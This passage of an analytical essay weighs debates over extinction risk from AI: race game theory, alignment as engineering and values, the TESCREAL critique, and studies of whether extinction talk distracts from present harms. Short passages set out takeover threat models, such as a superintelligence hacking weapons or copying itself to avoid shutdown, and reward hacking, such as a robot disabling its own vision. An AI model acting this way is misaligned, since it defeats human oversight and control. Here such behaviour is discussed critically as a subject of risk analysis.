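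Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can justify choosing an estimate of 2 per cent over one of 3 per cent. But a risk without a well-founded number may still be large, and the directors still have to decide. In the example, they need only judge whether a year's work would lower the risk by more than an eighth of a percentage point, though even that may be impossible to know. If so, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof, which is a question of values. Narayanan and Kapoor put that burden on a government that wants to stop the training, while someone who starts from the consent of the people at risk would put it on the company.

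### Two developers who agree and still race

Even directors who agreed about all of this might not stop. The table shows the payoffs for developers A and B, with A's payoff first in each pair.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 for pausing and 4 for racing. If B races, A gets 0 for pausing and 1 for racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so they both race and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and any payoffs in the same order would produce one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same payoffs for two states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task.

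Even if A and B both think that racing is wrong, their belief will change what they do only if it changes the payoffs. If guilt lowered A's payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, A would pause as long as B did. But A would still race if it expected B to race, because it would then get 1 for racing and 0 for pausing. Coxon described something similar at Anthropic, where he said the staff expected no one else to act responsibly.

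Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the view that states should race, and think the table overstates what a lone racer would gain. To dominate other countries, a state would probably need a large lead in AI, and its rivals could shrink that lead by stealing the model or sabotaging the data centre. The leader might also lose control of its own system. They therefore cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a state that races still never does worse than one that pauses, and does better if the other side races. Mutual restraint would be stable only while each side trusted the other. They also argue that a state that races gives its rivals a reason to race, while one that holds back can use diplomacy or deterrence to keep them from starting.

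*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines how bad a loss of control would have to look before pausing served a state's own interest. In its model, two states choose between pausing, which is safe, and racing, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the states think a catastrophe would do them little harm compared with the benefits of winning, both race. When they think the harm would be far greater, both pause. Between these extremes, either each state may be willing to pause if it is confident that the other will, or the leader may pause while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible widens the range in which pausing makes sense.

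The 15 per cent figure deserves some suspicion. Two of the co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues justify the figure from surveys in which the median forecast of extinction is around 5 per cent and between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. It is an assumption rather than a calculation from those results, though the four outcomes do not depend on the exact value.

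*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic about whether fear of catastrophe can deter racing. Suppose B will race whatever its rival A does, and a disaster would kill everyone no matter who caused it. A then faces the same danger whether it races or not, so only the prize affects its choice, and a bigger catastrophe wouldn't deter it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause makes the world safer, so the danger does affect the choice. The models differ over whether one developer's restraint reduces the risk to everyone, which would depend on how many rivals there are and how careful they are.

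*Strategic Preemption* proposes making developers legally liable for damage as a remedy. Liability falls only on the developer that causes the harm, so each developer still has to consider it when deciding whether to release a system. No one could sue after an extinction, but the same alignment failures would also cause smaller disasters, and a company that feared lawsuits over those would hesitate to release an uncertified system.

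In some circumstances there is no dilemma. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who develop AI unsafely earn 2 each per round, while two safe players earn 1 each. The unsafe pair do better overall until their accumulated risk passes about 13 per cent, so below that level both would lose, by their own payoffs, if they agreed to be careful. Outsiders might disagree, since the payoffs do not count outsiders' lives.

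People who favour treaties can fairly say that moral argument and good engineering won't be enough if each developer fears the others. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his colleagues have instead proposed that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this deserves study but warn that a state could mistake an ordinary data centre for a forbidden one and fire missiles at it.

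A treaty would also have to state when developers may start again. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely, and "strong public buy-in". Scientists could reach that consensus only through technical work, and the public would have to decide what risk it accepts. Strategy can delay the companies while this happens, but it can't establish whether superintelligence is safe or how much risk is acceptable.

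### Control as engineering

Six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to turn the subject into ordinary engineering in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). One of them, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. The paper dealt with accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design. They thought that talk of superintelligence often led to vague speculation and that accidents could be studied without it.

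"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates five research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster. If it earns its reward by seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision. It can't ask a person about every object, so it needs another way to learn that it may throw out a sweet wrapper but not a phone. It should try new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

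This approach is attractive because researchers can make progress while disagreeing about extinction and moral philosophy. They can change the robot's reward and see whether the vase survives. The work can also reveal problems that reasoning alone would miss. To protect the vase, a designer might penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings, but Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot would then try to prevent changes made by anyone else too. The designer could instead compare the robot's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident.

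Even the technical problem of avoiding side effects involves values. Amodei and colleagues remark that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes. The designer therefore has to know which changes people object to, and people disagree about that.

Engineering might do more to solve the ethical and strategic parts of the problem than ethics and strategy could do to solve the engineering part. If someone found safeguards that worked and required no extra time or money, careful developers would no longer fall behind, and the race would matter much less for loss of control. But a fully controllable AI would also obey a dictator. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this kind of misuse as a separate catastrophic risk, and if it led to permanent tyranny, it would be an existential catastrophe even though the technology worked perfectly.

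### Alignment as a choice of values

Some engineers hope to learn how to give an AI any goal first, and decide later which goal it should have. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, calls this the "simple thesis" in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) and doubts that it is true. He argues that the way engineers build a system may limit the values they can put into it. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. This resembles utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much happiness as possible. It fits less well with rights, which forbid certain acts even when they would increase total happiness. A company that chooses this method may therefore have leaned towards one moral theory before anyone has decided which values the system should have.

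Even if a machine could learn its values by watching people, Gabriel argues, someone would still have to decide whom it watches and whether to leave out cruel or fanatical people. What people do is also a poor guide to what they ought to do. Because people will continue to disagree about morality, he wants a fair procedure for choosing principles they could all accept, rather than asking engineers to find the true morality.

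In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate. They noted that large companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They held that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies people and institutions together with the machines, could limit both present and future dangers.

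The case for treating alignment as a matter of values is strongest for systems that will make important decisions on their own, and weaker for the narrow task of preventing escape. People with very different moral views could agree that a model should stop when its operators tell it to, and Gabriel allows for a "minimalist" form of alignment that aims only to follow some plausible set of values and avoid unsafe outcomes. His point about reinforcement learning is also somewhat less persuasive than it was in 2020, because language models learn the vocabulary of rights and duties from their training texts, even if they don't always act on it. But someone still has to decide who the operators are and how reliably the model must obey them before the company may release it, and those decisions are moral and political even when engineers make them.

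### Existential risk as an ideology

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who spent years as a longtermist, focus more on who defined the problem than on how to divide it up. In their 2024 paper on the "TESCREAL bundle", they argue that a group of related ideologies drives the attempt to build AGI. The letters stand for transhumanism (using technology to transcend human limits), extropianism (an organised form of transhumanism from the 1990s), singularitarianism (the expectation of runaway machine self-improvement), cosmism (spreading into space and re-engineering the universe), rationalism (training oneself to reason better), effective altruism (using evidence and calculation to do the most good) and longtermism.

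Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, writes that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, that the other ideologies are closely connected to it, and that discriminatory attitudes persist among their followers, including a preoccupation with IQ. The followers include current and former billionaires who have contributed tens of billions of dollars. On its page presenting the paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's institute DAIR accuses the movement of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

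Gebru and Torres see the promise of utopia and the fear of extinction as parts of the same outlook. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres says that "doomers" and "accelerationists" both imagine a future in which people become digital, live forever and colonise space, and that they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. If so, the two groups disagree largely about facts. Gebru and Torres disagree with both about values, because they do not want that future and object to a few wealthy people choosing it for everyone.

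Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label explains anything, since it covers a loosely connected set of beliefs. But Torres can point to real connections. Bostrom took part in the extropian movement and helped found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. These links help explain where the money and vocabulary came from, but they don't show that the risk is small. The estimate of 160 million expected deaths used no premise from any of the seven ideologies, and someone who rejected all seven could still refuse to accept a 2 per cent chance of being killed.

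The paper's best argument is about engineering. Gebru and Torres call AGI an "unscoped" system because its makers intend it to do almost anything. A builder can test a bridge because she knows roughly what loads it will carry, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a machine with no defined use. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems with clear, limited purposes. This argument doesn't depend on their claims about eugenics, and many people in AI safety would agree that current tests are inadequate. If Gebru and Torres are right, the directors have no good reason to trust their engineers' estimate of 2 per cent, or any lower estimate.

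## The argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms

Gebru and Torres attack the origins of the fear of extinction. The distraction argument is about the effects of that fear, and someone who believes the risk is real could still accept it. People who make the argument usually conflate several claims about how extinction talk affects public opinion, budgets, parliaments, courts and markets. Testing any of these claims requires guessing what would have happened if nobody had warned of extinction.

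| Claim about extinction talk | What should follow if it is true | What might have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| It draws away public attention | People who hear about extinction worry less about discrimination or deepfakes, and the media cover those harms less | Readers might have tired of stories about bias |
| It draws away researchers and money | Scientists and donors leave present harms for existential risk | The same donors might have paid for malaria nets and given nothing to AI ethics |
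| It fills lawmakers' agendas | Bills on present harms stall while bills on future systems advance | Industry lobbyists might have stopped the same bills |
| It lets firms escape liability | Courts or legislatures excuse a company because its AI "acted on its own" | Companies might have won the same protection by warning about lost jobs |
| It advertises the products | Investment and sales rise after warnings | Investors might have paid as much after trying ChatGPT |

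Most of the difficulty is in the last column, because investment, news coverage, legislation and fear all grew together after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, six months before the extinction statement. Even if articles about bias doubled in 2023, they might have tripled without the statement.

Even if talk of extinction is proven to divert attention from present harms, that might not be a mistake. Calling it a distraction assumes that existential risk deserves less attention than it gets.

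### Limited time and attention

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied to the extinction statement in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). Three of them do AI research at universities in Montreal, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. They accept that a superintelligence could in principle kill everyone, but think it extremely unlikely. They point out that an asteroid could also end humanity, and that governments spend little on preventing a strike because one is so improbable. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, that researchers can study only so many dangers, and that public attention tends to gather on one subject because people take cues from one another about what matters. In their view, making extinction a "global priority" would therefore take time and money from problems such as surveillance and biased decisions.

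Limited attention is a weak premise on its own, because it applies to every cause. A law against deepfakes takes up parliamentary time that could go to housing, but nobody calls it a distraction from housing. Richards and colleagues give a stronger example, in which preventing extinction conflicts with reducing present harms. To keep a dangerous AI from spreading, a government might restrict the open release of models and training data. That could make it harder to prevent monopolies or for outsiders to examine AI systems. Such a rule would set back work on present harms even if lawmakers had unlimited time.

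Meredith Whittaker objects on moral grounds. In a passage reproduced in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she lists people whom AI systems already threaten, including low-wage workers, Black people and disabled people. She says that waiting for a danger that also reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that harm to everyone else didn't matter until then. Counting articles or grants would not answer this moral objection. But it applies to people who would put off dealing with present harms, not to those who want action on both present harms and extinction risk.

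Talking Points Memo's *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse* (2026) raises a different concern, that extinction is a "grandiose distraction" from disasters that would leave survivors. It argues that people debate how a language model could make a deadly pathogen without laboratory staff, while nobody plans for, for example, a survivable war with AI systems on both sides. Many people in AI safety also work on dangers of that size, so the complaint is more about emphasis than about the field.

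### Who gets to speak

In *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, *Nature*'s editors argued that the picture of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to own it, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. They also thought this picture lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. They wanted consultations, including the British summit planned for autumn 2023, to invite researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most exposed to them. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) quotes the editorial and objects that the editors dismissed the risk without engaging with the arguments for it.

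The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and her colleagues made a similar criticism in a paper on AI and the "falling sky". According to the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, they accuse industry leaders and "spotlight-seeking luminaries" of monopolising the global discussion, and blame the reporters who invite these figures. They would still consider existential risk from AI, but together with other threats to humanity and the fair distribution of AI's benefits.

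In September 2026, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* cites the exchange as a case of journalists deferring to the industry. The presenter could have asked Hinton how anyone arrives at such a number.

### Advertising and liability

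An investor who believes AI could end civilisation has a reason to buy shares in AI companies, because a machine that powerful could presumably also do an accountant's job. After Coxon resigned, the news site Zeteo published two opposing essays. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that the threat is real. The technology critic Paris Marx replied in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World So It Can Fill Its Pockets*. An earlier Scientific American essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, contrasts "glorified press releases about existential risks" with wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination.

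Gebru developed the charge in several interviews that autumn. MDZ's *El discurso apocalíptico de la IA es una cortina de humo* reports her view that OpenAI uses advances in mathematics to impress laypeople and investors with a superintelligence that does not exist. On this account, politicians then act on press releases without consulting mathematicians, and Senator Bernie Sanders's bills follow announcements more and more quickly, which produces badly drafted laws. On 1 October she told Democracy Now! that the companies' leaders market faulty systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" and lobby to regulate themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. Duran (2026) interviewed her in November for *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* and asked whether the apocalyptic story was a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power.

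Gebru's point about Sanders fits badly with *Nature*'s. If talk of superintelligence produces bills faster, it is not weakening the case for regulation, though it may produce the wrong regulation. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* (2026), which shares her suspicion of the companies, admits that the September alarm got more lawmakers talking seriously about rules for AI.

Anyone who holds the sales theory also has to explain why tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products. Some technology executives do the same with existential risk. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that existing problems with AI deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. He had as much commercial interest in saying so as Altman had in saying the opposite, and Agüera y Arcas's job at Google raises the same suspicion about the essay he co-wrote.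 Companies are not the only ones who might profit from talk of extinction. Gary Marcus, quoted in Science and Culture's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026), guesses that "doomers" may have raised close to a billion dollars, and thinks their constant focus on the end of the world has made things worse.

Some critics judge whether extinction warnings are sincere by what the people giving them do. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that if the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* (2026), the AI researcher Sara Hooker also asks why Altman and Amodei don't act on their fears. She notes that Altman thought GPT-2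 too dangerous to release and that the model now seems quaint. But a developer may believe its own warnings and still carry on because it fears its rivals. That doesn't answer Hooker's other objection, that when a few large companies negotiate a slowdown, they set the pace for everyone else, including smaller firms that never agreed to it.

The claim about liability rests on a different mechanism, which The Contrarian describes using the writer Dan Davies's phrase "accountability sink", meaning something that lets people pass responsibility along until nobody holds it. The article argues that the more people discuss what an AI might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do now. That is plausible as a description of how people talk, and Gebru and Mitchell made the same complaint about LaMDA, but only a court ruling or a statute would show that anyone escaped liability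 this way. Extinction warnings could also hurt a company in court, since one whose chief executive had signed the 2023 statement would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

### Three tests for each effect

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument formally. Their first premise lists four effects of extinction talk:

- more hype and investment;
- executives who dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation;
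- companies that steer public debate towards future risks;
- political leaders who concentrate their proposals on future systems.

The argument depends on the premise that if extinction talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that extinction talk caused the rise, and they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of extinction. They add that more investment could pay for work on present problems as well as future ones.

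Executives are prominent in the debate, but academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the extinction statement. Governments usually listen to rich companies, whatever the subject. These companies' lobbying for self-regulation could well distract from present harms, but for-profit industries lobby for it even when nobody is talking about extinction.

The evidence that companies steer the conversation towards the future is weaker. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, the chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company withdrew the feature for further testing. Frightening the public would also be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened voters tend to want more regulation.

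In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the linking premise, because attention and resources do not always come from a fixed stock. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased and toxic text from training data may do nothing to reduce the risk from a superintelligence. They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported".

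That verdict is fair given the evidence they had, but an "unsupported" claim may still be true, and the paper offers little evidence about what would have happened without extinction talk. ChatGPT is a plausible cause of the investment boom, but the paper does not test how much the warnings added. The Californian example is ambiguous too. The legislature had already spent time passing the bill on catastrophic risk before Newsom vetoed it, and the bills he signed don't show how many others might otherwise have reached him. OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company's agreements discouraged staff from reporting safety risks to regulators, but that evidence hardly bears on the question, since a company can silence its employees and still let its chief executive talk about extinction.

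Much of the paper's data on attention and funding comes from a blog post that Erich Grunewald published in December 2023, well before the alarm of 2026. Risto Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on existential risk and would be embarrassed by the opposite conclusion. That is a reason to want the same tests from someone without a stake, but not a reason to reject the reasoning, which anyone can check. The four effects leave out liability and the movement of researchers between fields, so the paper's conclusion doesn't cover everything that critics allege. The formal premise asserts all four effects, but a critic needs only one of them to be real and harmful.

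### Why a small probability may be enough

The philosopher Huw Price was unimpressed by *Nature*'s editorial. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the seals on the booster rockets warned that the cold made it too dangerous to fly. NASA officials objected to a delay, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and seven astronauts died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but engineers at the agency put the risk at about 1 in 100.

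Price suggests commercial flying, with roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude safety standard for AI. With 8 billion people at stake, even a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths. Anyone who wants to set existential risk aside would have to be confident that the chance is lower than 1 in 10 million. Price doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to be so confident when scientists as eminent as Stuart Russell disagreed, and he calls the editors' dismissiveness "little short of reckless".

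Richards and colleagues anticipated part of this when they compared fear of superintelligence to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it would outweigh every other concern. Price's standard avoids this problem because the death of everyone alive is a finite loss, so a small enough risk doesn't meet it. He concedes that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable objection in principle, but replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. His reply depends on those estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor argue nobody can justify.

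Price makes a good case against ignoring existential risk, but it doesn't refute most of the distraction argument. A low bar for taking a danger seriously doesn't determine how much time or money it should get, and attention to one real danger can still displace attention to another. Richards and colleagues want some research on existential risk to continue. They and Price disagree mainly about how much, and his principle can't settle that without an estimate of how likely the risk is.

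### Rivals, complements and status

Many people in AI safety think worries about AI are like the goods economists call complements, such as printers and ink, where demand for one raises demand for the other. A reader who has learned to distrust AI companies over one danger may listen more readily to warnings about another. On this view, worries about AI compete for attention with unrelated subjects, such as sport or property prices, rather than with each other. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have tested the effect on readers directly by showing people different headlines.

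Some remedies may also address both present harms and extinction risk. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats, and that people should discuss both. Price adds that early choices about a technology can limit later ones, so rules for today's systems will affect what anyone can do about more powerful ones.

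The hospital comparison works less well for someone who thinks extinction from AI is absurd. Whittaker calls it a ghost story. If newspapers were full of reports that the hospital was haunted, a doctor trying to get the wards cleaned might reasonably fear that the public would stop taking complaints about it seriously. The doctor would want to say publicly that ghosts don't exist, even if the reports brought more journalists to the building. So whether worries about AI reinforce one another may depend on how credible the audience finds each one.

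Some people who fear extinction explain the charge of distraction as a contest over status. Nobody says that reporting on police incompetence distracts from police corruption, because the same reformers usually campaign against both. In AI, different people lead the two causes, and many of them dislike each other. On this view, if governments act on existential risk, they implicitly admit that Yudkowsky was right and Gebru was wrong, and people will take him more seriously on everything else.

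This explains the bitterness of the dispute better than a shortage of newspaper space does. But it is speculation about motives, and it applies equally to people in AI safety who belittle their critics. It also partly supports the critics' argument. If a parliamentary committee hears Hinton and doesn't invite Gebru, nobody may ask about discrimination in hiring at the hearing. One subject can displace another because of the status of the people who speak about it, which is roughly what *Nature*'s editors and Jecker's group complained of.

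### Checkpoints on the way to catastrophe

Richards and colleagues also think that work on present problems would itself protect humanity from a dangerous AI. A superintelligence would need people to supply electricity, chips and repairs, so it would have reason to keep them alive, much as humans have reason to preserve the plants that produce oxygen. It could do without people only if mining, shipping, chip factories and power stations all ran automatically. Automating them would take a long time, and people could stop at any stage. A superintelligence could kill on a large scale if it controlled autonomous weapons, but governments would first have to build them and hand over control. Richards and colleagues call these stages checkpoints. To stop a machine from talking people into helping it, they would rely on the kinds of public education and software that already protect people against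 scammers.

Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) cites another sceptic, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects people to see existential dangers coming in time to change course. The psychologist Steven Pinker says people can avoid a malevolent, tamper-proof doomsday computer by simply not building one.

Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after the invention of a superintelligence would fail. Such a system would by definition be much better than people at planning and persuasion. It might earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons, and copy itself elsewhere before anyone could turn it off. It might also become so entangled with power grids and banks that turning it off would cause widespread disruption. They have more hope that people could decide not to build one. But developers would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance, even though models have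 shown abilities that nobody predicted. Competitors would also have to agree to stop, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 open letter called for.

Part of this reply relies too heavily on the definition. A system clever enough to profit on the stock market would still need people to build a chip factory. Richards and colleagues are right that this physical dependence would delay any attempt to do without humanity, but they are wrong to assume that people would be safe because they were needed. Farmers depend on their cattle and have good reason to keep them alive, but the cattle have no control over the farm. A permanent loss of human control would be an existential catastrophe even if people survived to maintain the power stations.

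Someone also has to watch the checkpoints. A government that had never considered how an AI might escape control wouldn't know which stage of automation to worry about. Swoboda and colleagues make a similar point about the proposal to focus on familiar human failings, such as carelessness and greed, instead of superintelligence. Reducing those failings would help with many dangers, but we can't find out which failings matter most for extinction unless someone studies how extinction might happen.

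### The charge in reverse

Some people who fear extinction say that attention to present harms distracts from it. One version of this argument is that campaigns against bias made "AI safety" sound like political censorship to many American politicians, who then stopped listening to warnings about loss of control. Another is that removing visible faults such as racist output makes a model easier to sell, so work on present harms speeds up development and leaves the problem of control unsolved.

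Richards and colleagues write that prioritising existential risk may impair work on known harms, but "The converse is not true." Their premise that attention is limited doesn't support this asymmetry, because an hour that a committee spends on deepfakes is also an hour it doesn't spend on superintelligence. The asymmetry has to come from their claim that work on present harms also guards against later ones. That claim holds for defences against manipulation and for keeping AI away from nuclear weapons, but probably not for cleaning toxic text out of training data.

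Newsom's decisions in 2024 come closest to an example of the reverse effect. When he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk, he complained that it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised models. The effect may therefore exist, but what caused the veto is much less clear. Newsom also said that the bill could burden California's AI companies and hinder innovation, so he might have vetoed it even without any concern about deepfakes. The laws he signed also did not prevent the legislature from trying again. Anyone who rejects the claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms because nobody has shown causation should reject the reverse claim too.

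## Experiments and surveys on what people worry about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction talk draws ordinary readers' attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments on 10,800 people and reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The data mostly support that conclusion, though less firmly than the title suggests.

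### Five headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi had three groups of participants each read five headlines with a few lines of text under them. One group's headlines warned of catastrophe from AI, another's described present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's praised AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

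Everyone then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. In Study 1, in February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this "capability" question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in Study 2, in May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons two separate questions: how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. In Study 3, in June, they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions. Nobody took part in more than one study.

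The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
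| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of getting an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance. The adjusted P values are higher to correct for this.

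The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for present harms are rises, though only the first is too large to put down to chance. These six rows show no sign of distraction, but they also don't prove that fear of extinction makes people more worried about everything else.

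In Study 2, after reading about extinction, people expected present harms to matter 0.42 points less on a ten-point scale, perhaps because a biased hiring program looks small beside the end of humanity. This fits the distraction argument. The adjusted P value of 0.051 just misses the usual cut-off, but that isn't evidence of no effect.

Study 3 is a better reason to doubt the fall, because it found a small rise. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so a fall as large as 0.42 is very unlikely among the people it sampled. Study 3 also had a larger sample, and each participant rated every statement, while those in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. But half the participants in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so the results may differ because British readers react differently.

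Regardless of what they had read, participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing present harms. They rated the impact of the two about equally, probably because they rated anything serious highly and the scale left little room to rate extinction higher. It is less likely that they thought the end of humanity was no worse than misinformation and job losses.

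### The limits of a single reading

Comparison with a control group shows how the five headlines changed people's views, at least within a few minutes of reading them. But many people in the control group had presumably already heard during 2023 that AI might end humanity, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on people who were familiar with the idea. If the letters of 2023 had permanently drawn people's attention away from discrimination, the control group would have been affected too, and the comparison would not have detected it.

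Ratings also let participants give every concern a ten, whereas an editor has to choose what goes on the front page. Asking people to rank AI's effects comes closer to the kind of competition critics have in mind, and Hoes and Gilardi did this in their first two studies. They also measured whether participants would support or sign a petition for responsible AI development and, in Study 2, whether they favoured policies to govern AI. Their article lists all of these among its 19 outcomes but gives results only for the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact. A drop in signatures would be a bigger problem for opponents of the distraction argument than a drop in ratings. The data are public, so other researchers can check whether signatures fell.

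Freire and colleagues say the results count against a simple form of distraction within individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. They discuss the results alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI obscure documented social and environmental harms. The experiments did not study the people who allocate research grants and parliamentary time, so voters could stay just as worried about deepfakes while a ministry dropped the issue from its programme.

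Hoes's conclusion was narrower than the article's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay that takes the danger of extinction very seriously, calls the results "rather definitive" and says the extinction headlines clearly increased concern about present harms. The increase was clear in Study 1, but in the larger Study 3 it could easily have been due to chance.

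The essay also quotes Arvind Narayanan, who has argued alongside Sayash Kapoor that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year before Hoes and Gilardi published. He distinguishes between distracting individuals and distracting the coalitions that lobby for laws, and thinks neither has happened. His admission carries some weight because he has no wish to promote fear of extinction, but his view of the coalitions is one observer's reading of events in Washington.

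A commenter under the essay points out that the experiments don't show whether attention to present harms lowers fear of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi could have estimated this effect, because one group read only about present harms, but they just plot that group's ratings.

### Question order, campaign messages and a lecture

A student on an AI safety course surveyed 82 people, asking some about AI safety first and others about AI bias first. Starting with safety didn't lower concern about bias on any of three measures: how significant people thought the problem was, whether they supported policy on it, and whether they supported funding research into it. Starting with bias didn't lower concern about safety either. The one clear effect was that people who began with safety were more supportive of policy against AI bias.

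That is the opposite of distraction, but the sample is very small, and three measures in two directions make six comparisons. Even if question order had no effect, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one of the six would look significant. The result fits what the larger experiments found, but it is weak evidence on its own.

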